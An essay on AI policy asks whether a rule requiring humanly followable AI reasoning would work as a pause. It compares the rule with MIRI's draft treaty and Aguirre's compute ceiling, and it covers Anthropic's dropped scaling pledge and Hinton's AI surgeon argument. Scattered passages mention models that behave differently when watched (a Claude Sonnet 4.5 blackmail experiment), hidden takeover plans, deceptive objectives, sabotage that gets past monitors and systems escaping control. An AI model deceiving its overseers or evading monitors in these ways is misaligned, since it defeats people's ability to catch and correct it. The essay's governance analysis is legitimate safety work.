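Publication may also not be enough to preserve readable reasoning if developers can profit by giving it up. Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describe a coordination problem in which every developer might be better off if they all kept monitorable designs, but each may fear that competitors will switch to cheaper ones. They consider voluntary agreements between companies, domestic policy and international agreements.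 Which of these is needed depends on what monitorability costs developers compared with its benefits to society. A public promise might be enough to keep a company from using hidden reasoning if it saved 2% of the company's computing bill, but the promise would probably need legal backing if the saving were 80%.

Delaney and colleagues also recommend steps that they think make sense however much the rules would limit capability. Developers would publish monitorability tests, governments would prepare ways to verify compliance with future rules, and outside researchers would study how to monitor and control other architectures. These measurements would also help with drafting the stricter rules, because lawmakers can't sensibly choose a maximum depth or a pass mark for sabotage tests without knowing how present models score.

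The table compares the five wordings. Those in the first two rows could limit capability only if it is also true that no explainable or followable system could reach the same performance with more compute.

| Wording | What it forbids | How a developer could comply | Effect on capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain decisions afterwards | Important automated decisions about people without an explanation | Test which inputs changed the result and report them | Usually a small cost, with a possible cap in fields such as lending |
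| A person can follow the reasoning behind every output | Outputs based on reasoning the permitted reader can't follow | Train for legible reasoning, add explanations that reflect it, or withhold outputs | Possible cap with an unaided reader, moving gate with better aids |
| Limit the architecture | Latent recurrence, or opaque serial depth above a maximum | Build wider models, use mixtures of experts, or write more steps | A cost that may rise, with no cap in theory |
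| Pass a sabotage test | Internal use of models that can get serious sabotage past a monitor | Improve the monitor or undo the change that weakened it | Moving gate |
| Disclose the evidence | No type or level of AI system | Report architecture measures, test results and policies | Small cost, with possible indirect effects |

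## Whether a legibility rule would work as a pause

If no frontier developer could yet meet a legibility rule, they would all have to stop, even without a declared ban. Some people therefore call such a rule a soft pause. Governments could also limit AI openly, by declaring a pause or capping training compute, and detailed proposals exist for both.

### A declared pause and a compute ceiling

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence, has drafted a treaty to bring about that halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead it. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation), or use more than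 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. New training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller ones would not. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the treaty would forbid training another model on that scale.

In *How to not build AGI*, from Keep the Future Human, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes capping training at 10²⁷ FLOP, 1,000 times the treaty's ceiling. Developers would have to report any training above 10²⁵ FLOP. He would also cap the speed at which a system runs at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, about what 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do at full speed. Frontier training compute is growing fivefold a year, and at that rate a 1,000-fold increase takes a little over four years.

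| | Legibility rule | Declared pause (MIRI's draft) | Compute ceiling (Aguirre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Use or release of systems people can't follow, and possibly building them | Large training runs, and research towards more capable general AI | Training and running systems above the ceiling |
| Systems affected | Opaque ones of any size | New ones above 10²⁴ FLOP | Any above 10²⁷ FLOP, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second |
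| What ends it | People learn to read the systems | Governments agree that the main dangers are under control | An international agency raises the ceiling |
| If rivals refuse | Nothing, unless lawmakers add something | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force as a last resort | Export controls on chips, and the US may lift its own pause |

### What developers would have to stop doing

A developer can work out a training run's compute use before starting it. But unless a legibility rule limits the architecture, nobody can tell whether people can follow a model's reasoning until there is a model to examine. Aguirre expects enormous pressure to use a powerful system once it exists, and someone could also steal it. For similar reasons, Scher and colleagues want to stop dangerous systems before anyone trains them.

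A legibility rule that covered only release would leave companies free to use opaque systems internally, including to build their successors. Governments have shown they can restrict access to finished models. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. But neither measure would have kept a company from training a more capable model in the meantime.

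A legibility rule could go further than a pause in one respect. MIRI's draft lets people keep running the models they already have, but a strict legibility rule that covered existing systems could take GPT-6 Astra away from its users. Users would notice that loss much sooner than a halt to training.

A ceiling on compute still lets capability rise as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁸ FLOP today would fit under Aguirre's ceiling in about two years. He would let the international agency lower the ceiling to compensate. The treaty would instead ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, along with the design of better AI chips.

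Under a legibility rule, developers could keep adding compute and researching better methods as long as people could follow the resulting systems' reasoning. The rule would work as a pause only if legible systems stopped improving, and it wouldn't slow anyone down if they improved as fast as illegible ones.

### Four imagined systems

Suppose a developer trains two harmless systems with 10²³ FLOP each. One is a helpdesk assistant that writes out its reasoning in plain English. The other forecasts rain from satellite images, and nobody can follow how it reaches a forecast. The developer also trains two agents with 10²⁸ FLOP each, both capable of planning and carrying out an attack on a power grid. One writes out every step of its plans in plain English, and the other reasons in neuralese.

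| System | Legibility rule | Declared pause (MIRI's draft) | Compute ceiling (Aguirre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak and readable: helpdesk assistant | Allows | Allows, with inspection | Allows |
| Weak and opaque: rain forecaster | Stops | Allows, with inspection | Allows |
| Strong and readable: plain-English agent | Allows | Stops | Stops |
| Strong and opaque: neuralese agent | Stops | Stops | Stops |

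A legibility rule would stop a harmless forecaster whose reasoning people can't follow, but allow an agent that reasons in plain English and could black out a city. If a criminal told that agent to attack the grid, its readable reasoning wouldn't protect anyone. The criminal could read the reasoning too, and that might help him correct the plan.

Supporters of the rule can reply that an overseer who reads the plan can stop it. This is an advantage over the neuralese agent, especially if the danger comes from the system's own intentions rather than its user's. But it depends on somebody reading the plan in time and having the power to intervene. A rule that only requires reasoning people *could* follow ensures neither, so lawmakers would have to add a duty to monitor the system and act on the findings.

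Lawmakers could easily exempt the rain forecaster by excluding narrow systems or applying the rule only above 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule would then stop only the neuralese agent. The plain-English agent would still pass, because these exemptions don't change how the rule applies to it.

The two compute limits do well here partly because the dangerous agents took 100,000 times as much compute as the harmless systems. If a new method let someone train the neuralese agent with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, the run would fall below both ceilings. Aguirre's ceiling wouldn't stop it, but a legibility rule without a compute exemption would. MIRI's inspectors might also refuse the run, since the treaty would allow only approved techniques at that scale.

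### When people learn to read the systems

Someone has to decide when a declared pause ends. The treaty would have no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), experts agree that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse are in place. They think this could take decades.

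Under a legibility rule, a developer may use a system once people can follow its reasoning, so nobody has to declare a pause over. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks permission to proceed is a neglected part of what he calls capability restraint. He thinks a single long pause is the wrong model. A legibility rule roughly matches the one he prefers, in which standards apply again at each new level of capability and developers have a realistic way to meet them.

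The restriction could end within months if developers found a readable design as capable as the opaque ones, or trained translators that faithfully explain opaque reasoning. People could then read a system's plans without necessarily knowing how to give it the right goals. Reading the plans would help them learn how, but the restriction would have ended before they had met any of MIRI's conditions.

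It could also come late, if systems improve faster than the tools for reading them. With the moving gate in the earlier illustration, a system scoring 216 on the Epoch index would arrive about two years late, and one scoring 230 four years late. The rule might also slow the research needed to end it. Researchers learning to read large opaque systems need some to practise on. A ban on building them would leave only smaller ones, and methods that work on those might not work on larger ones. Limiting only use and release would avoid this problem, but it would allow the dangerous systems to be built.

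The pause might never end if the best reasoning in a field is too complicated for anyone to learn. Lawmakers who meant only to set a condition would then have passed a ban. They could repeal it, but that would mean giving up the principle that people should be able to follow what these systems do.

Even when the tools exist, somebody has to decide whether they are good enough. A company with a finished model worth billions has a strong incentive to insist that experts can follow the model's reasoning, while people who want AI stopped can look for a step the experts missed. Carlsmith warns against very high standards for lifting restrictions, such as formal proof that further development is safe, because waiting is also dangerous. A legibility rule could become that strict if inspectors insisted on understanding every step.

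### Rivals who do not comply

Epoch AI estimates that open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the frontier by about four months. At a rate of 14 points a year, that gap is about five points on Epoch's index. A rule that delayed complying developers by three months would erase most of their lead. If it delayed them by ten months, as in the earlier example where legible systems needed four times the compute, open models that ignored the rule could end up six months ahead.

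This assumes that open developers would keep their present pace. They might slow down, because some of their progress comes from copying frontier methods and training on the output of leading models. The four-month figure also leaves out any lead that companies hold in models they haven't released. Still, a country that imposed the rule alone would have little time before people could get more capable systems from developers outside it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They expect that if China joined the pause but it wasn't enforced elsewhere, someone else would catch up in a couple of years.

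Carlsmith distinguishes between "burning a lead", where a developer slows down but stays in front, and dropping out of the race, where it accepts falling behind. A government that orders a three-month safety check knows it is probably asking for the former. It can't know which it is asking for with a legibility rule, because the delay lasts until people learn to read the system, and how long that takes doesn't depend on how far ahead the developer is.

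Over a longer period, better methods let rivals catch up even with far fewer chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Methods would probably improve more slowly if fewer people worked on AI, though AI systems that do research could speed this up. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably enforce limits on compute for at least a few years, but that enforcing them for decades would be very hard. If people needed 20 years to learn to read the systems, rivals would probably have built those systems long before then.

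### Whether rivals could trust one another

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American AI companies increasingly agree they need to slow down, but each would lose out by doing so alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. Carlsmith thinks rival countries may be in a more hopeful position, because the winner of the race could die too.

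In his example, a country that builds superintelligence first faces a 50% risk of human extinction, and letting its rival build it first means a 60% risk. If both hold back, the risk falls to 10%. Suppose the country values a surviving world that it leads at 1, one that its rival leads at 0.5, and a shared one at 0.75 (these values are only illustrative):

```
Rival races:        race and win     0.5 × 1     = 0.5
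                    hold back        0.4 × 0.5   = 0.2

Rival holds back:   race             0.5 × 1     = 0.5
                    hold back        0.9 × 0.75  = 0.675
```

The country should race if its rival races and hold back if its rival holds back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to the plan. Both countries have a reason to keep an agreement if each believes the other is keeping it. Carlsmith adds that some leaders may not believe in the danger at all, and they would race whatever their rival did.

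Compute limits are easier to check from outside than legibility. Large data centres are hard to hide, and a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips. MIRI's draft would require monitoring of every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Someone evading the limits with 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

Whether a model's reasoning is legible depends on details that companies keep secret, so a foreign inspector would have to examine the model closely. Carlsmith points out that the model's owners would expect whatever the inspector saw to reach their rivals. They might refuse the inspection even if they wanted the agreement to work.

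A treaty on compute could make a legibility rule easier to enforce. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would check the code of every training run above 10²² FLOP against a list of approved techniques. If the list left out latent reasoning, the inspectors could also enforce a limit on architecture. The legibility rule would then depend on the same inspections as the pause.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

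Anthropic's experience suggests what happens to a conditional pause when competitors haven't agreed to one. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023 required it to pause training "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy set capability levels with safeguards for each, and required Anthropic to pause if the safeguards weren't ready before it reached the next level. Like a legibility rule, the policy allowed progress only while a condition was met.

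Anthropic removed the pledge on 24 February 2026, 29 months after making it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company reasoned in part that one company's commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that Anthropic will no longer pause if it believes it isn't ahead of its competitors. In Carlsmith's terms, Anthropic had promised to drop out of the race if necessary, and now promises at most to burn a lead.

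The change was less of a reversal than it seemed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by someone who had pushed for the change, says that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. It acknowledges that Anthropic was responsible for the impression of a firmer promise. Anthropic's freedom to revise its policy makes the example more discouraging for voluntary legibility rules, because any company that adopted one would probably want the same freedom.

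A law would be harder to escape than a company's promise, since the company can't rewrite it and its domestic competitors have to obey it too. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down without regulation, so they might find a law easier to accept. But lawmakers would hear the same argument about foreign competitors. Aguirre's plan allows for this. In the example in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, the United States first pauses training above the ceiling, then tells other countries it may lift the pause if they don't do the same.

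### The request for a way to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Its 1,134 initial signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They fear that once AI systems do most AI research, capabilities may grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They believe the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow frontier AI development deliberately, and they want the US government to support an international effort to build them. They don't call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes.

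A legibility rule would address part of the concern behind calls for a pause, because it would stop systems from advancing beyond what people can follow. If AI systems doing research produced designs that nobody understood, those designs would have to wait until someone did. The rule would also give developers a strong commercial reason to pay for better tools for reading AI reasoning, which neither a declared pause nor a compute ceiling does.

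But the signatories want people to be able to choose when to slow down, writing that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). A government with a working compute ceiling could lower it after an accident and raise it later. A legibility rule would not give the government that control. If the accident involved a system whose reasoning everyone could follow, the rule would not slow the next system.

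## Whether being a capability limit counts for or against the rule

If requiring AI reasoning to be humanly followable does limit what AI systems can do, that limit could be a serious objection to the rule or the main reason to adopt it, depending on how people, or the systems themselves, would have used the extra capability.

### A burden on inhuman thinking

Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes about AI, was looking for an alternative to a pause when he considered a law requiring developers to make their systems' decisions explainable. Many people already want explanations when a computer refuses them a loan. McCluskey doesn't think this alone justifies a law that might cripple AI progress, but he thinks the same law could also make AI less dangerous. His case runs roughly as follows:

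1. Systems that think in inhuman concepts are harder to align than systems people can hope to understand.
2. An explainability law would cost the developers of inhuman systems substantially more.
3. It is better to slow the dangerous approaches most than to slow all of them equally.

Therefore, an explainability law has an advantage over a general pause.

On this argument, a limit on capability counts in the law's favour only if it falls mainly on dangerous systems. McCluskey expects the slowdown to be only "modestly connected" to how risky AI is. That seems right, because a strict rule would block the harmless rain forecaster described earlier but allow the agent that reasons in plain English and can attack a power grid.

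The second premise also depends on how well regulators can check an explanation. McCluskey would check it by changing the inputs, as lenders can. For a system that classifies photographs as showing a bush or a tree, changing one pixel at a time would produce a list too long to read. He would therefore have other specialised, carefully vetted AI systems pick out features such as the plant's height and test those.

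In McCluskey's harder example, people ask a system whether it plans to take over the world. It might answer no only because it expects to fail, and rewording the question wouldn't reveal this. Testers would have to find the system's belief about its chances, alter it, and ask again. McCluskey notes that the system might then attempt a takeover, though he would rather that happened during a test than at an unexpected time. Researchers have swapped *spider* for *ant* inside a model, but finding a belief like this is much harder, and a developer might falsely claim to have found it.

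He also expects any such law to be either too broad or full of loopholes, and doubts that a strong one could pass before some alarming event. After some initial enthusiasm, he ended with a "lukewarm endorsement". His caution seems justified, because if explanations are easy to fake, the developer of an inhuman system can comply with very little effort, and the argument loses its second premise.

### Staying within human limits on purpose

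McCluskey would accept some loss of capability in return for safety. The AI company Conjecture went further and made the limit part of the design. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposes systems that reason as people do and stay at a roughly human level. They would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess".

These systems could run on neural networks or ordinary programs without copying the brain, as long as their reasoning followed the steps a person's would and nothing unaccounted for happened in the background. The company calls computation that nobody understands "Magic", and it would use as little of this as possible and keep track of where it remained. As a test, replacing the people in any scheme with these systems should change little about how the scheme works.

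The argument for a limit is that laws and workplaces control people reasonably well, partly because no person is vastly more capable than everyone else. A system that stayed within human limits could fit into the same institutions and would tend to fail in familiar ways. People could then use such systems to research how to make more capable AI safe. Conjecture admits that this is a slower path to general AI and a malicious user could still do great harm.

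But limiting each system doesn't limit what many of them can do together. If a company ran 30,000 human-level systems day and night, it would have the equivalent of about 126,000 full-time employees, all of whom might share the same faults. Institutions designed for people might not cope with such a workforce appearing in a week. The proposal would probably also need to limit numbers and speed. Conjecture also concedes that much human intuition is what it calls Magic, so a system could reason like a person and still be hard to understand.

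A reader commenting on *Cognitive Emulation* on the online forum LessWrong objected that the plan would matter only if Conjecture was extraordinarily successful. A law binding every developer would avoid that problem. However, a legibility rule would serve Conjecture's purpose only if it capped capability at around the human level. If people can follow reasoning that is far better than any they could produce themselves, a system could comply with the rule and still be much more capable than they are.

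### Who has to prove what

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that developers bear the burden of proof. On his view, being unable to meet a safety requirement is no argument against it. If a company can't show that its nuclear power station is safe, the regulator shouldn't relax the standard because the company finds it difficult. Applied to legibility, the argument would be:

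1. Anyone who wants to expose others to a grave risk must first show that the risk is acceptably small.
2. Developers of the most capable AI systems want to expose everyone to such a risk.
3. They can't show that it is small unless people can follow the systems' reasoning.

Therefore, they shouldn't build or use these systems until people can follow the reasoning.

If this is right, any cap the rule imposes marks the level above which developers can't show that their systems are safe, so it isn't a defect of the rule. Developers can raise the cap by finding a way to show that more capable systems are safe.

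The third premise is the weakest. Someone could accept Russell's principle and ask for different evidence, such as a passing result on a sabotage test or a reliable way of reading a model's internal numbers. The principle covers what regulators should do when a developer can't meet a justified requirement, but they still have to decide which requirements are justified. A law requiring engineers to explain every eddy of air around a wing would ground all aircraft, and airlines could fairly reply that safety doesn't require such explanations.

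Critics can also say that a ban exposes people to risk, because they may die of diseases that a more capable system would have cured. Russell's supporters can answer that endangering people is worse than failing to help them. Most of us accept some such distinction, since we wouldn't let a surgeon kill one healthy person to save two patients with the organs. But the distinction matters much less if the people in danger have agreed to the risk. A cancer patient can choose a risky operation for herself, but she can't agree for everyone else to a system that might harm them. The burden of proof should therefore be much heavier for a system that endangers bystanders than for one that endangers only its willing users.

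### The AI surgeon

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, gave the best-known example of what people might lose. In February 2020 he asked his Twitter followers to imagine that they had cancer and could choose between an AI surgeon that couldn't explain how it worked but cured 90% of patients and a human surgeon who cured 80%. He then asked whether they wanted the AI surgeon to be illegal.

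```
AI surgeon:      1,000 × 0.9 = 900 cured
Human surgeon:   1,000 × 0.8 = 800 cured
Cost of a ban:                 100 cures per 1,000 patients
```

The only other premise the argument against a ban needs is that it is wrong to leave 100 curable people uncured unless doing so prevents something at least as bad.

The figure of 100 also assumes that no legible system can beat the human surgeon. If developers could build a legible AI surgeon that cured 88%, there would be 20 fewer cures per 1,000 patients under the rule. If their legible system could match the opaque one after the ten-month delay in the earlier example, a hospital with 1,000 such patients a year would have about 83 fewer cures in total, instead of 100 fewer every year. Hinton's example is therefore a strong objection to a rule that caps capability, but a much weaker one to a rule that only delays it. *It is not "accuracy vs.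 explainability"* (2022) disputes the framing of accuracy against explainability, arguing that trustworthy AI needs both.

An average can also hide who benefits. Kate Crawford, an AI researcher, replied to Hinton that a system trained mostly on white men might do worse for women and Black people. Suppose that the training data represented 800 of the 1,000 patients well and the other 200 poorly (the rates for each group are invented):

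| Surgeon | 800 well-represented patients | 200 poorly represented patients | Total cured |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 760 (95%) | 140 (70%) | 900 |
| Human | 640 (80%) | 160 (80%) | 800 |
| Whichever does better for the group | 760 | 160 | 920 |

A ban would mean 120 fewer cures in the first group and 20 more in the second. Sending each patient to the better surgeon, human or AI, would cure more people than either banning the AI or using it for everyone. *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* argues more generally that the right choice depends on how much the patients the AI fails overlap with those human surgeons fail. But hospitals could measure this by recording results for each group, even if nobody could follow the AI's reasoning. Crawford's objection is therefore a reason to test in more detail, and gives little support to a legibility rule.

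*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* offers a different reply. It argues that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate opaque one, which gives designers a reason to build it. Suppose the opaque system cures 90% of patients, human surgeons cure 80%, and an interpretable system cures 87%. If hospitals used the interpretable system for everyone, it would cure 870 patients in 1,000. If they trusted the opaque system with only half of their patients and left the rest to surgeons, 850 would be cured. The opaque system would lead to more cures only if hospitals used it for more than 70% of patients. This could persuade a manufacturer to make the interpretable system, but it doesn't show that the law should stop hospitals from using the opaque one if they want it.

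### When every copy fails at once

Human surgeons make different mistakes from one another, but every copy of an AI surgeon may have the same hidden fault. Suppose there is a chance p that the fault exists and makes every operation fail. The AI then cures 900 × (1 − p) patients in 1,000 on average. If p is 1%, that is 891, compared with 800 for human surgeons, so a ban would still mean 91 fewer cures. A ban leads to more cures on average only if p is above one in nine.

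A small chance of total failure has little effect on the average number of recoveries if the failure affects only the patients. Some people might give up a few expected cures to avoid a 1% chance that nobody recovers. But a hospital would normally notice the failures long before they reached every patient. If nine patients in ten usually recover, the chance that three particular patients in a row will not is only one in 1,000, so a run of failures would soon lead someone to suspend the system.

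The danger is much greater if the fault stays hidden for a long time, or if the system can harm people outside the hospital. Suppose it treats a million patients before anyone discovers the fault, and the failure also kills X other people. If we count each uncured patient as one death, a ban saves more lives on average when

```
p > 100,000 / (900,000 + X)
```

| Other people killed (X) | Chance of failure above which a ban saves lives |
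|---|---|
| None | 1 in 9 |
| 1 million | 1 in 19 |
| 100 million | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 8 billion | about 1 in 80,000 |

No ordinary surgical system could kill eight billion people, so the last row would apply to a general-purpose system that could perform surgery among many other things. Such a system would probably bring benefits well beyond surgery, which would raise the threshold. If those benefits came to 10 million lives, the chance of killing everyone would have to be above about one in 800. The calculation also assumes that the ban removes the risk entirely. If it only halved the risk, each threshold would double.

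Estimating p is much harder than estimating a cure rate. After a million operations, people would know the cure rate to within a fraction of a percentage point. But if the fault appears only in circumstances that haven't arisen yet, a perfect record is little evidence that the fault is absent. Reading the system's reasoning might reveal it in advance. This argument for legibility is much stronger for general-purpose systems than for surgical ones, because p is harder to bound and X could be enormous.

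### What Hinton said in 2018 and endorsed in 2025

Hinton objected to explanation requirements in a 2018 interview, quoted in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*. He thought it would be "a complete disaster" if regulators insisted that developers explain how their AI systems work. People can't explain most of what they do either, he said, and someone who has to explain a hiring decision will make up a story. He wanted regulators to judge systems by their performance, such as whether a self-driving car has fewer accidents than a human driver.

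Heather Roff of the University of Cambridge criticised Hinton for calling himself an expert on technology and not on social policy, because technical decisions have social consequences. Her criticism doesn't answer his point that the explanations might be invented, though she may be right about the responsibilities of scientists.

In July 2025 Hinton endorsed the paper by Korbak and colleagues on monitoring chains of thought, which is compatible with his 2018 position. His 2018 example was a network that recognises a pedestrian in an image. It writes nothing while it works, so any explanation has to come afterwards, whereas the 2025 paper is about models that write out their reasoning. The paper also does not propose a legal mandate. Someone could support the paper and still think it disastrous to require an explanation from every neural network.

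Hinton may also have changed his mind. He left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and testing a system's performance is less reassuring when the system can recognise the test. But the endorsement alone doesn't show that he has. We also can't tell from the interview or the endorsement whether he would support a binding legibility rule for the most capable systems.

### Judging systems by their results

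In "Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions" (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that regulators should care more about whether careful tests show a medical AI to be accurate and reliable for a particular use than about whether anyone can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, which was sensible because they had good evidence that it did. Many treatments that made sense in theory turned out to be useless or harmful.

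False explanations can do harm. Babic and colleagues warned in 2021 that reasons generated after the fact may not be a system's actual reasons, and called their apparent advantage "fool's gold" (quoted in *The AI/ML Wars*, 2022). *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) accepts that such explanations are only approximate, but argues that they can still make clinicians working with AI more accurate. Each claim may be true of some explanations, and testing could show which ones help.

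London's argument is persuasive for a program that reads scans but less so for an agent. Unlike aspirin, an agent might behave differently when researchers are watching, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have done in the blackmail experiment.

People also want more than accuracy from a decision. Doctors sometimes propose stopping a treatment they think is futile. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, disputes about this often arise because the reasons are unclear, so a more accurate but unexplained prediction might not resolve them. *"Just" accuracy?* claims that fairness requires explainability when AI helps to allocate scarce medical resources. If patients are entitled to reasons, a high cure rate cannot substitute for those reasons. But this entitlement supports a duty to explain decisions about people, and that duty would do little to limit the capability of AI systems used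 for other things.

If regulators don't require legible reasoning, they need another basis for allowing opaque systems. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* would let a doctor use an opaque system when she can independently confirm its answer, as a writer can check a spellchecker's correction. She can do this for a diagnosis she had overlooked, but she can't confirm in advance that an operation will succeed.

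Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, propose a more general standard, modelled partly on how societies license surgeons. Regulators would authorise a system only for a specific use, and only if that use met all six conditions:

- the authorised use has clear limits;
- others can check the outputs independently;
- someone monitors performance after release;
- a named person or organisation is accountable;
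- people affected can ask for reasons and appeal;
- the authorities can withdraw permission, under conditions set in advance.

A system that failed one condition couldn't make up for it by doing very well on the others. This standard could limit capability too, because nobody could authorise a system to act independently in a field where its outputs can't be checked. Hinton's surgeon would probably pass the second condition, since doctors can count how many of its patients recover.

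The standard also depends on monitoring that often doesn't happen. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. The documents for only 62 of them (9.0%) included a forward-looking study of how the device performs after release. Anyone who would give up readable reasoning in return for monitoring should first confirm that the monitoring will happen.

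Konrad and colleagues accept that inspecting a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive objectives, but reply that understanding a system doesn't necessarily let people control it. In one clinical study, there was a gap of 53 percentage points between how well hazards could be detected in a model's internal numbers and how well its answers reflected them. Finding a problem may therefore not be enough to fix it, but regulators can still keep a system out of use when nobody can fix it. This makes the concession about detection important for a system that might be pursuing hidden aims, particularly since its developer may run it internally before seeking permission to deploy it.

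### The charge of disguise

Some opponents of a legibility rule object to its effects and also doubt its supporters' honesty. They suspect that the supporters want to stop AI and chose the rule as a cap on capability, while talking only about transparency.

A supporter of the rule may expect a slowdown without wanting one, just as a doctor who gives morphine for pain may expect drowsiness without wanting it. The slowdown is a hidden purpose only if the supporter backs the rule in order to cause it and gives only other reasons in public.

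Hiding a purpose is wrong mainly because it keeps people from judging what they are being asked to accept, and failing to mention a side effect can do the same. If a supporter expects the rule to stop frontier development but tells lawmakers it will require only a little extra compute, she deceives them even if all she wants is transparency. A supporter who openly says the rule will probably stop development tells them what they most need to know, even if she doesn't describe all her motives. Supporters and opponents should therefore both be honest with the public about the effects they expect. This includes any opponents who talk about cancer patients but are worried mostly about their investments.

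This leads to an argument that people who want a pause should ask for one:

1. People should know the main expected effect of a rule before they decide on it.
2. If supporters present a pause as a transparency rule, many people won't know its main expected effect.
3. Supporters who want a pause could avoid this by asking for it openly.

Therefore, they should ask openly.

There is also a practical reason. As the previous section showed, a transparency rule is an unreliable way to pause AI development. People who supported the rule because they secretly wanted a pause would also have an incentive to make it worse at providing transparency. They might oppose a better tool for reading AI reasoning because it would let development continue. If the public discovered their motive, people might also stop believing honest warnings about AI.

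People can honestly support the same rule for different reasons. Someone refused a loan may want AI reasoning to be followable so they can learn why, a safety researcher may want to catch sabotage, and a third person may want AI to develop more slowly. None of them has to share the others' reasons or pretend to. The economist Bruce Yandle gives the example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists sincerely supported on moral grounds even though bootleggers also favored them for bringing in customers.

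McCluskey says openly that he was looking for an alternative to a pause, that much of the popular support for explanations comes from a motive he dislikes, and that the law might come close to banning AI progress. Someone who would prefer a pause but thinks it unattainable can support a legibility rule just as honestly, as long as she doesn't hide what she expects the rule to do.

The reply shows that a mixed alliance can be honest, but the alliance may split once a new tool lets people follow the most capable systems. Its members can reduce this risk by writing into the law what evidence would satisfy the requirement and who would judge it. A supporter who refuses to name any such evidence gives some reason to suspect a hidden purpose, though she may not know what evidence would be enough.

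### How one fact supports opposite conclusions

Many of these disagreements would remain even if everyone were honest and accepted that the cap exists.

| Question | Fact or value | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a cap, and at what level? | Fact | Attempts to build more capable legible systems |
| How likely is an opaque system to cause a disaster? | Fact, though hard to measure | Incidents, and tests on models trained to deceive |
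| How much would legible reasoning reduce that chance? | Fact | Experiments with monitors that can and can't read the reasoning |
| Is endangering people worse than failing to cure them? | Value | Moral argument |
| How much should the lives of future people count? | Value | Moral argument |
| Are people entitled to reasons for decisions about them? | Value | Moral argument |

In the last row of the surgeon calculation, a ban saves lives on average if the chance of killing everyone is above one in 80,000. Someone who puts the chance at one in 1,000 should therefore support the ban, and someone who puts it at one in a million should oppose it, even if they care about exactly the same things.

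Now suppose they agree on one in a million, but one of them also counts the future people who would never live if humanity died out. If those people would number 100 times today's population, the threshold falls to about one in eight million, so she should support the ban. Her disagreement with the other person is now about values, which experiments on AI systems can't settle.

A cap on capability can't count for or against the rule on its own. People who think systems above the cap would mostly cure diseases will see it as the rule's main drawback, while people who think those systems would probably escape human control will see it as the main benefit. New evidence about the cap could also move people in opposite directions. If a developer built a system far above the supposed limit whose reasoning people could still follow, those who had opposed the rule because it might hold back cures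 could drop that objection, but those who had supported it to keep AI at a human level would need a different rule.
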